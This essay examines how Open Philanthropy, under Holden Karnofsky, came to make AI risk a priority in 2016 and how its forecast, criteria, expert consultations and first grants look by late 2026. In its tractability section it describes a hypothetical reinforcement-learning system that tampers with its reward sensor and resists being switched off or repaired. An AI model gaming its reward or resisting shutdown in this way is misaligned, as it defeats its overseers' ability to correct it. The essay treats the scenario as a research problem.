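Karnofsky also asked what else might change the world as much in 20 years. He considered advances in biology, cheap clean energy and new manufacturing methods, along with several kinds of catastrophe. Apart from pandemics, he did not think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI. AI might also speed up almost all of them.

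### Importance: what could go wrong

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, for example by improving medical diagnosis and making roads safer. He did not think the most serious risks applied to the systems of 2016. He divided those risks into three groups.

Misuse meant that authoritarian governments, terrorists or other people seeking power might use AI to develop an extremely powerful technology. He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and permanent.

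The main accident risk was that an AI might very effectively pursue a flawed goal, as the staff had described in 2015. A system might also fail to notice that its circumstances had changed. People might not catch the problem, because a harmful strategy can look like a clever one and might appear only in complicated real situations that no test had covered. If institutions were racing to use powerful AI, they might also skip precautions.

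The remaining risks, such as unemployment and inequality, would follow from widespread use of AI. Karnofsky gave these less attention because they would probably develop gradually, were less likely to become global catastrophes and already interested more people.

His view of accidents was more moderate than might be expected from the 2015 report, which discussed losing control of AI more than anything else. He said that a catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI, and that its overall likelihood did not seem high once he allowed for people's efforts to prevent it. His 10% estimate therefore includes some systems that could not cause such an accident. He had also heard very different opinions on the size of the risk and thought he might change his own within a year.

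Even so, Karnofsky believed the stakes were so much higher than in any area of American policy that they outweighed a 90% chance that the problem would not arise within 20 years. The calculation below illustrates this. Only the first column of probabilities comes from him. He gave no figures for the other inputs, which are assumed for the example.

| Case | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Assumed chance of a catastrophe if it arrives | Assumed deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths |
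|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain arrival, for comparison | 100% | 5% | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Karnofsky's moderately robust minimum | 10% | 5% | 1 billion | 5 million |
| Karnofsky's highly robust minimum | 1% | 5% | 1 billion | 500,000 |

Allowing for uncertainty about arrival divides the expected loss by ten, or by a hundred in the last row, but the result is still very large. By comparison, the US National Research Council's estimate of 91 asteroid deaths a year comes to about 1,800 over the same 20 years. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make the AI figure larger. But the figure depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance. At 0.01%, the middle row falls to 10,000 deaths.

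More importantly, the table shows the size of the problem, not what a donor could achieve. If Open Philanthropy's grants removed a thousandth of the risk in the middle row, they would prevent 5,000 expected deaths. High importance could make up for a low chance of success, but grants with no chance of reducing the risk would prevent no deaths.

Karnofsky chose 20 years because he thought a philanthropist should treat something that might happen within that time as urgent, since donors had often waited a very long time for results, especially when helping a new field grow. If he had seen no real chance of transformative AI by 2036, he would still have wanted to work on it, but more slowly.

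### Neglectedness: what the money was missing

Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI in 2016, and Elon Musk's gift had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants for safety research. Karnofsky claimed that very little of the total spending went towards reducing the gravest risks, and that the people who thought about those risks were mostly separate from the people who built AI.

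Karnofsky considered the amount of technical work dedicated to AI risks small compared with the number of open questions. The few organisations that focused on the risks generally had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had substantial experience of mainstream AI research. Leading researchers had that experience but little professional reason to spend time on the subject. Some laboratories had informally expressed interest, and many strong academics had applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants.

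Policy had a similar gap. Karnofsky wanted experts to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to different scenarios involving transformative AI, and what the early signs of each might be. He especially wanted plans for preventing misuse, which the staff had found to be the least analysed subject in 2015.

Musk was now focusing on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor working on these risks at a similar scale. Government agencies seemed to face heavy constraints, and individual donors gave less or were interested in other aspects of the problem.

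The main doubt was whether philanthropic funding would still be needed in the future. Several well-funded laboratories wanted to reduce the risks, and Karnofsky admitted that they might eventually do all the useful work themselves. His case for philanthropy was strongest for research that companies had little commercial reason to do, such as planning for a government's misuse of AI. It was weaker for work on making systems reliable, since customers would pay for reliability.

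### Tractability: Karnofsky's "biggest reservation"

Karnofsky had long considered AI risk important and neglected, but he had doubted that anyone could do much about it. He thought transformative AI might easily be more than 100 years away, and he had put a lot of weight on his argument that early technical work would be obsolete by then.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was the forecast that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years. If it did, its methods were more likely to resemble those of 2016, so current research was more likely to help in the case he wanted to prepare for. He had also talked to more people about specific technical problems and now believed there was plenty worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

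The first reason is logically sound, but it means that his ratings of importance and tractability were not independent, because an early arrival of AI raised both. If the forecast was badly wrong, both ratings would need to come down, and only the second reason would support early technical work.

Karnofsky's list of technical problems was similar to the one Amodei and Steinhardt had given in 2015, but put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, received the game's score as its reward and learned which controls to press.

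Karnofsky asked what might happen if a much more capable system were not confined to a video game. It might find that it could get the highest possible reward by altering its reward sensor to always report the maximum. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. Altering the sensor would formally be a correct solution to the problem its programmers had set. The system might find this solution only once it was sophisticated and had learned a great deal about the real world, so it could pass every earlier test and still be dangerous. Researchers would need to design a system that pursued a real goal in the world even though it could observe that goal only indirectly.

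The example is more precise than the paperclip factory that the staff had borrowed from Bostrom in 2015, and a machine learning researcher could study it in a small simulation. Karnofsky thought that such work might produce a solution, or a step towards one. It might also improve present-day systems or, whatever its results, bring in people who would work on later risks. He believed that philanthropy was good at patiently supporting growing fields, and Open Philanthropy was already taking this approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy.

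He was less sure about research on policy and misuse, where he had only a preliminary feeling that useful work was possible. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably slow down beneficial systems or drive research abroad, and that people funded to study misuse would have a reason to attract attention to it. But he thought there was already a risk that governments would act too soon, so he was interested in funding careful public analysis of when regulation would make sense, even if the answer for the foreseeable future was that it would not.

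Technical research might also show how much attention misuse deserved, since people could concentrate on misuse if accidents proved easy to prevent. If accidents proved hard to prevent, the research would be even more valuable.

Karnofsky concluded that there was "a reasonable amount of potential", and that this was enough given how important and neglected the cause was. Tractability had been an objection and was now acceptable, though not a strength.

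### Staff time, networks and the danger of doing harm

Several of Karnofsky's considerations did not fit under the three criteria. Staff time was still scarcer than money, so he usually preferred causes with "shovel-ready" grants, meaning good opportunities that staff could investigate quickly. AI had few of these. The work he had in mind would take a great deal of senior staff time, and he did not know how long it would take staff to find as many grants as they had in other focus areas.

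This was a strong practical argument against prioritising AI, but Karnofsky overrode it because he thought the stakes justified the time it would take. He expected this work to lead to better grants in later years, and he promised a formal review after about a year. Money played only a small part in the 2016 decision, and he was not sure the staff would find any very large grants that year.

He also thought a donor could easily make matters worse. Warnings about AI had already contributed to exaggerated stories in the press. Such stories might lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks. Supporting particular lines of research without the approval of leading scientists could make those scientists take safety research less seriously.

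Karnofsky believed the best protection was to know both the leading AI researchers and the people most worried about the long term. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and Karnofsky's advisers had contacts in the major laboratories. He wanted panels of experts to judge research proposals, as they had for the Future of Life Institute. These contacts were a reason to think that Open Philanthropy could do the work better than another donor, but most of his evidence that the work was worth doing also came from them.

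### Twenty-five conversations

In about the two months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy's staff tried to test their views outside this circle. They asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers they did not know well for a conversation, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They had spoken with 25 of them by the time Karnofsky wrote. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were students and junior researchers.

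The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers they spoke to had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally to support Open Philanthropy's views and goals. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations made Karnofsky slightly more positive about the cause.

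A slight change was about right. The conversations showed that most researchers did not find the plans absurd, which mattered to a funder that needed their cooperation. But approval from people who have not studied a question is weak evidence about the answer, and researchers may be polite to somebody who is about to fund their field. The refusals also matter, because if all ten people who had not yet talked to the staff were strong sceptics, there would be twelve among the 35, about a third, counting the two already known. That assumption is extreme, and some of the ten may just have been busy, but it shows that the low number of sceptics proves little.

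Karnofsky listed his own reservations at the end of the post. He acknowledged that his forecast was highly debatable and that he could not share all of the evidence for it. Planning for such a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, which would make early work on them look like a waste. He also repeated his worries about press coverage and about the laboratories doing the work anyway.

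He also feared that Open Philanthropy was in an echo chamber, with effective altruists and his closest advisers reinforcing one another's views. The same few advisers had contributed to the forecast, the list of technical problems and the funder's contacts with researchers, so a shared mistake could have affected all three. The staff's 25 conversations were a check on this, but most of the people they talked to had not considered the questions closely enough to find such a mistake. Karnofsky decided to accept the risk, in keeping with his essay on hits-based giving.

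### The forecast with ten years left

By December 2026, AI had not clearly met any of Karnofsky's three descriptions, but it had moved much closer to the one about scientists. The non-profit evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. If they kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass a working month of 170 hours around September 2027.

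Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Scientists have to choose what to investigate, so models would have to improve further at this before AI could meet the description.

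Earlier in November, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company Amodei now heads. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. As with Karnofsky's conversations in 2016, outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

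Naam (2026) objected in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared them with data on AI's use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

This is a serious objection to forecasts for 2027, but it matters less for 2036. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. The delay would be longer if AI is also improving more slowly on real work, and Naam reported that the gap had been growing.

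Mathematics has been the greatest surprise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd found that forecasters had mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most.

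AI is further from meeting the description about jobs. Todd, who expected rapid progress, had not yet seen a large effect on GDP or employment. AI could have the necessary ability before such effects appeared, but much of the world's work in 2016 was physical, and success in software and mathematics is weak evidence that AI can build houses or harvest crops.

Forecasters have defined their milestones differently, so the estimates below are not directly comparable.

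| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI by 2036 | At least 10% |
| Cold Takes | 2021 | Transformative AI by 2036 | More than 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, average of experts | April–May 2026 | AI with an impact comparable to agriculture's, or greater, by 2040 | 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2039 | About 20% |
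| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |

In 2021, Karnofsky also estimated on Cold Takes that transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 24% chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture's and an 11% chance to a greater one, for a total of 35%. The 20% is their 80% median chance that such AI arrives before 2100, multiplied by the 25% chance they gave to it arriving by 2039 if it arrives before 2100. They answered before METR's November findings.

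Those findings were the main reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Even if the forecast is right, AI that can do all white-collar work would meet Karnofsky's description about jobs only if that work accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016.

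80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), from the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, describes AI that can do practically everything people can do, but its writer was not certain whether this would happen.

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which now looks cautious. If transformative AI arrives by then, that will not prove that 10% was the right figure, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

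Karnofsky's reasoning is easier to check. Todd attributes recent progress to training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four extend deep learning, and Karnofsky had thought progress might come that way. In 2016 he named unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, as an open problem that might slow the field dramatically. Instead, training models to predict ordinary text, which needs no labels, became the basis of later systems.

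## Was it the criteria or the beliefs behind them that changed?

Between 2012 and 2016 the funder published five judgements relevant to AI risk. Only the one from May 2016 rated the cause separately on all three criteria, so most entries in this table summarise longer passages by its staff.

| Date and source | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012, Karnofsky | Huge stakes, but a more than 90% chance that the Singularity Institute's distinction between safe and unsafe goals would not matter | No rating; only two organisations worked directly on the risk | Low: early research would probably be obsolete and might do harm | No support for the Institute |
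| June 2014, Berger | Could conceivably cause a global catastrophe | Very little philanthropic money | Doubtful, though Karnofsky thought a small chance of success was enough | Tentative third among catastrophic risks |
| March 2015, GiveWell | High | Unclear after Elon Musk's gift | Promising research, but uncertain openings for donors | Joint second priority |
| August 2015, Open Philanthropy | Plausible risks with extremely large stakes | A few small organisations, besides Musk's gift | "Intuitively plausible" that research would reduce the risk | None; the report was a basis for further study |
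| May 2016, Open Philanthropy | Extremely high | High | Reasonable | Major priority |

Tractability rose the most. Low tractability had been the main reason for turning the cause down, but it came to be rated good enough. Neglectedness fell into doubt and then recovered. After Musk's gift, Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, so that the cause had stopped being promising just as he saw the case for it. During 2015 the staff studied the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, and Daniel Dewey surveyed the whole field for them. By May 2016 Karnofsky saw major gaps that a philanthropist could help fill.

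Karnofsky's view of the cause's importance is harder to trace, because he gave two accounts of it. In May 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, and that his main reservation had been tractability. In September he put the importance of AI risk first among the subjects he had changed his mind about. He meant above all the value alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want.

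Earlier records support both accounts. GiveWell (2011) published notes of a conversation that February in which its interviewer told the Singularity Institute that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a friendly AI, if somebody could build it first, would be "astronomically beneficial". Fifteen months later Karnofsky thought it very unlikely that the difference between friendly and unfriendly AI would matter. He had accepted the size of the possible harm from the start, but his estimate of its likelihood rose. A single rating for importance combines size and likelihood, so it can stay high while the estimate of likelihood changes a great deal.

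### Why the experts were silent

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that the question that had mattered most to him since he first heard of the alignment problem in 2007 was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned about it. He answered it more fully in a personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Until about 2012 he believed that an important topic would usually have a community of recognised experts. The Institute's staff did not seem to be those experts, and the people who might be did not endorse the Institute. He concluded that these people probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas himself, so he gave more weight to the lack of endorsements than to any argument.

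This explains why he wrote so much about tools and agents in 2012. He had noticed the distinction years earlier but had not thought it important. In 2011 the Institute's supporters could not explain to his satisfaction why future AI systems would be agents, while friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool natural. He began to suspect that this was the experts' unspoken reason, so his best-known objection was partly a guess about what computer scientists were thinking.

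In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014 he guessed that useful work was possible and that nobody was doing it.

The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tested Karnofsky's guess about hidden counterarguments. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to what the Institute had been saying for years without much success. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and friends reported that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument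 about tools against the book. After the Puerto Rico conference he decided that his guess had been wrong, although he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

His new explanation was that no academic field is "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. These risks combine technical and social questions, do not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and belong to no particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of the Institute, by then called MIRI.

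This one change of belief affects all three criteria. If experts have sound reasons for ignoring a risk, the risk is probably small, there is little to do about it, and the lack of funding is no mistake. If they have not examined it, the lack of funding suggests an opportunity, and their silence is only weak evidence about the size of the risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that a donor gives the case for worrying about AI a 50% chance of being right. The donor expects experts to be silent 90% of the time if the case is wrong and 10% of the time if it is right. Their silence then lowers the chance that the case is right to 10%. If the donor instead expects silence 80% of the time even when the case is right, the chance falls only to 47%. Reinterpreting the silence removes an objection but leaves the donor at about 50%, so Karnofsky needed other reasons to make AI a priority.

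One of Holden Karnofsky's changes of mind came from developments in the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning seemed to make it very hard for programmers to see how a system reached its conclusions, which he had counted on their being able to do in 2012. He had recognised both possibilities then and thought them unlikely. Because this change rested on evidence about AI itself rather than on anyone's opinion of it, other people could check his reasoning.

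### Effective altruists as peers

Karnofsky had also distrusted the people who brought him the idea. Around 2007 he met people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who later became associated with effective altruism. They pointed him to Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which concludes in about five pages that anyone who wants to do the most good should try to minimise existential risk. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, they tended to say that the arguments seemed crazy but were hard to refute.

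Karnofsky enjoyed this community's style of debate and suspected that his enjoyment was a weakness. Its members had few impressive achievements, and some seemed to fail at fairly simple projects. MIRI's staff also seemed to think that they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else. He left this out of his 2012 essay but later called it an important reason for his doubts. In the 2011 conversation, the staff had said they were still laying the groundwork for such a project, which might one day cost several million dollars a year.

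By 2016 he considered effective altruists the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group". He thought they had been early and right about AI risk, and several of their organisations had lasted longer and run better than he expected. He had believed that many of them relied on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but in conversations like the one that Muehlhauser and colleagues published in 2014, he found that the leading staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally expected to show that their scenarios had at least a 1% or 10% chance.

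He was also struck that when Open Philanthropy applied its criteria to many causes between 2013 and 2015, most of the causes that excited effective altruists turned out to be outstanding. His examples were farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risk. He took this as a sign that the movement's enthusiasm predicted what he would find promising after more investigation.

The convergence is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sides had worked separately, because groups that share a goal, a method and several advisers often agree whether or not they are right. Shulman had advised the staff on catastrophic risks, Beckstead had consulted for the funder before he joined it, and many employees identified with the movement. Both groups also wanted to do as much good as possible and looked for large, neglected problems.

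### Ideas without feedback

The third change was in Karnofsky's view of what makes an idea promising. In 2007 he thought that reasoning alone was very unreliable, and that good ideas came from "feedback loops" (trying something, seeing how it goes, adjusting and trying again) or from competition that weeds out failures. AI risk work had neither, since nobody can practise preventing a catastrophe. A funder who insists on feedback will therefore rate such work low on tractability, whatever the facts about AI.

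Historical cases weakened this belief. GiveWell Labs staff reviewed 100 claimed philanthropic successes, many of which seemed to have gone roughly as planned with little feedback along the way. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the US defence research agency DARPA had produced great value despite facing little competition or accountability. Karnofsky was especially impressed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions his contemporaries found repugnant. Bentham supported equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and opposed slavery and the death penalty.

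Karnofsky recognised an obvious weakness in this evidence. People remember Bentham partly because later generations came to agree with him, and forget reformers whose simple logic led to foolish conclusions. To allow for this, Karnofsky looked up famous scientists to see how often they were badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found fewer cases than he expected. He did most of this reading in his own time and kept no good records, so nobody else can repeat the test. The evidence gives some reason to drop the rule that feedback is essential, but it does not show how often ideas without feedback succeed.

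Feedback in AI safety has since improved. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, lists 39 projects he would like to see. The interviewers describe earlier safety work as frustrating and short of feedback, and say he thinks researchers now have plenty of well-defined tasks. This fits his 2016 admission that few grants were ready to make. It also suggests that a donor with a strict rule about feedback would have stayed out of the field until much of the early work was over.

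Dropping the rule changed the standard of evidence and did not depend on any new fact about AI. The criterion kept its name, but Karnofsky was now willing to call a cause tractable on grounds he would have rejected in 2007.

### What Karnofsky conceded and what he defended

Karnofsky said he had misjudged what the experts' silence meant, and he hoped to recognise the next cause of this kind faster. He said he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument, and would give more weight to arguments that interested effective altruists. He would also spend more time investigating strange-sounding ideas, and would need less proof before deciding that experts had simply not engaged with one.

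He did not think he had been "mistaken", by which he meant that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he had clung to his view out of stubbornness, bad logic or a wish to avoid low-status people. He had discussed the arguments at length with the people who made them, who had pointed out possible fallacies to him. New observations had changed his mind gradually, and he remembered no moment when he discovered a plain error. But he accepted that others had learned more than he had with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him.

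He kept several of his older positions. He would still not bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw, and he thought some effective altruists were too ready to do so. He still recommended GiveWell's top charities to people with little time to investigate, and rejected the claim that giving to them was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations. He also wrote that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, or more so.

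His new habits have a downside that he did not estimate. A funder who is quicker to assume that experts have not engaged with an issue will find more neglected problems, but will also be fooled more often by bad arguments that experts ignore for good reason. Karnofsky drew the lesson largely from AI risk, and in 2016 he called that case far from settled.

### The echo chamber

In May 2016 Karnofsky worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community had "overly reinforced" his view of the cause's importance.

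Karnofsky's general answer was that a funder looking for rare, large successes has to take this risk, as he had argued a month earlier in his essay on hits-based giving. His more specific answer was that it would be unwise to discard what he had learned from the three advisers behind his forecast just because they were close friends. Friendship had let him listen to many long, detailed discussions, and few other researchers had both the knowledge and the willingness to spend so much time on speculation that would not help their careers.

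This is a fair account of how he came to his view, but it gives a sceptic nothing to examine.

Karnofsky also considered whether new friends had changed his mind. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and knew the community much better than he did. He called his social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one", because his other housemates were less involved and he saw few effective altruists socially outside work. But where he got his information matters more than whom he lived with. Friends told him what AI researchers thought, supplied the forecast, and helped to choose the technical problems that made the cause look tractable.

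By June 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky had already changed his interpretation of the experts' silence. He got the new interpretation from people he knew, but later evidence supported it. Researchers did not dismiss the book, though he had expected them to, and most of the 25 researchers his staff interviewed in 2016 had not spent much time on the risks. Public evidence was therefore enough to justify giving up the theory that experts had hidden counterarguments. The influence of a small group is most worrying for the forecast of at least a 10% chance within 20 years, which got no comparable check.

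In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein contrasted effective altruists who favour charities tested in randomised trials with others who are "obsessed with much more speculative threats", such as killer AI. He said the second group reasons from thought experiments in which all possible future people count. That reasoning is closer to "Astronomical Waste" than to Karnofsky's own. In 2012 Karnofsky rejected the view that the loss from an existential catastrophe is so great that preventing one should dominate every other concern. His 2016 case for prioritising AI risk rested on a substantial chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which would matter to people already alive.

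Another criticism, made in *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models*, is that the probabilities in Joseph Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI are "directly guessed". A reader had cited the report in the funder's defence, and the reply was that it was quite detailed but not quantitative enough, although Carlsmith had mainly wanted to set out the arguments. The same objection applies to the 10% in Karnofsky's forecast. A detailed model would still contain guesses, but critics could replace them one at a time and see how much the answer changed.

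Other writers have focused on the money. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes AI fellows who work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and are paid by an organisation that Open Philanthropy finances. It argues that they may be crowding out other worries about AI and helping companies with ties to the network. In 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Future of Life Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded, had "in part won over" Karnofsky.

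The two articles show why expert agreement became less informative after 2016, though neither shows that the belief about AI was false. When one donor pays for much of a field, people who share that donor's concerns can get jobs in it more easily. Family ties raise a similar doubt, since Karnofsky (2024) acknowledged in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was married to the president of a major AI company.

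Defenders within effective altruism have pointed out that Open Philanthropy published much of its reasoning in 2016, including the awkward parts. Most of the criticism above relies on what it published. But a group can describe its reasoning honestly even if none of its members would notice a mistake in it.

### How the same criteria could have led to a refusal

Karnofsky said his forecast would have changed if the list of open problems had been longer, if his advisers had been more doubtful, if the surveys had given a much later date for a 10% chance of very capable AI, or if trends in computing had shown that machines with the processing power of a human brain were still several decades away. The table adds the other beliefs on which the decision rested. Karnofsky gave the result in the first row, and the others are inferences from his reasoning.

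| What he believed in 2016 | The opposite belief | Ratings it would lower | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | A negligible chance | Importance, tractability | Still a focus area, but with less priority |
| Experts had no strong unspoken objections | They had sound ones | Importance, tractability | Refusal, much as in 2012 |
| AI companies would leave important work undone | They would do all of it | Neglectedness | Money and staff time for other causes |
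| Research could already help | Everything done now would be obsolete | Tractability | Waiting until the technology was closer |

Something close to the second row happened in June 2014, when Berger and Karnofsky applied the same criteria to AI in the same post and disagreed. The criteria could not settle the matter because Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, while Karnofsky suspected that those researchers had not looked closely at the question.

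The criteria still affected the result. The staff had begun to study AI because the stakes seemed high and philanthropists seemed to be ignoring it, which is what a search for important and neglected problems should turn up. The criteria also kept the stakes from deciding the matter alone. GiveWell had agreed in 2011 that unfriendly AI might end humanity, but Karnofsky held back for years because he could not see what a donor would achieve, which would not have been a reason to wait if he had cared only about the size of the problem.

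But the criteria set no minimum for tractability and no limit on how far high importance could make up for a poor rating elsewhere. In 2012 Karnofsky wanted a positive reason to think that the Institute's work would help. In his 2014 note he was willing to support work on AI with a fairly low probability of making a difference, because the stakes were so large. Part of the change came from his judging one organisation in 2012 and a whole field in 2014. The rest was a decision to give tractability less weight, which he made before the forecast and the conversations about technical problems had raised AI's tractability rating. If he had kept the stricter standard, or shared Berger's reading of the experts, Open Philanthropy would probably have given the senior staff time to biosecurity, which had led its list in 2015.

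## How did the assessment turn into grants?

Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research in 2015, about nine months before it made the cause a major priority. Its early grants were small by later standards, and its staff published long explanations of them that included their doubts.

### Borrowing a panel's judgement

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of Elon Musk's $10 million on its 2015 research competition. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, and Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May they told the Institute to expect at least $1 million more from them. They sat in on the review panel's meeting in late June, concentrating on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of their grant. According to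 GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged strongest. The competition supported 37 projects, on subjects from algorithms that learn people's preferences to human control of autonomous weapons.

The staff relied on the panel because they thought it too early to know which research would matter once AI became dangerous. They favoured some approaches, such as explaining an AI system's decisions, but had little confidence in these preferences, so they wanted experts from many backgrounds to try many approaches. They also wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, since a talented researcher whose proposal was rejected might never return to the subject.

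The extra money probably paid for extra research. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, and the Institute had to spend it evenly over three years, which made one-year projects awkward to fund. The staff thought some of the added projects might have found funding elsewhere, but doubted that most would have.

The Institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several applicants complained that the application was too long for so little money. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite having strong proposals. The staff suspected that this was one reason why deep learning, the method on which Karnofsky would base his forecast a year later, was under-represented among the winners.

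GiveWell also listed its staff's ties to the applicants. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff. Five had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Beckstead's former employer. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The outside panel also gave some protection against favouritism in such a small field.

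### Paying MIRI in spite of its research

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had turned down four years earlier, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) gives the date and amount, and also mentions "strong reservations about MIRI's research".

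The staff had reached those reservations after an unusually thorough review. MIRI sent them five recent results it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers reviewed the four that had been written up as papers, and the staff commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the decision-makers and advisers then met for a day.

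Most of the results concerned how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements that would take too long to prove or disprove, a question in mathematical logic. MIRI believed that a theory of ideal reasoning would help people design reliable AI. The reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one notable exception. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' discussion by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made the cause urgent for Karnofsky. The staff therefore rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

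They gave several reasons for paying something:

- They were unsure of their own verdict, since few people were qualified to judge the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about it.
- MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it.
- It might bring more researchers into the field, and a wider range of ideas.
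- Some of its staff had begun a second research agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning.
- It could use the money at once, and its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.

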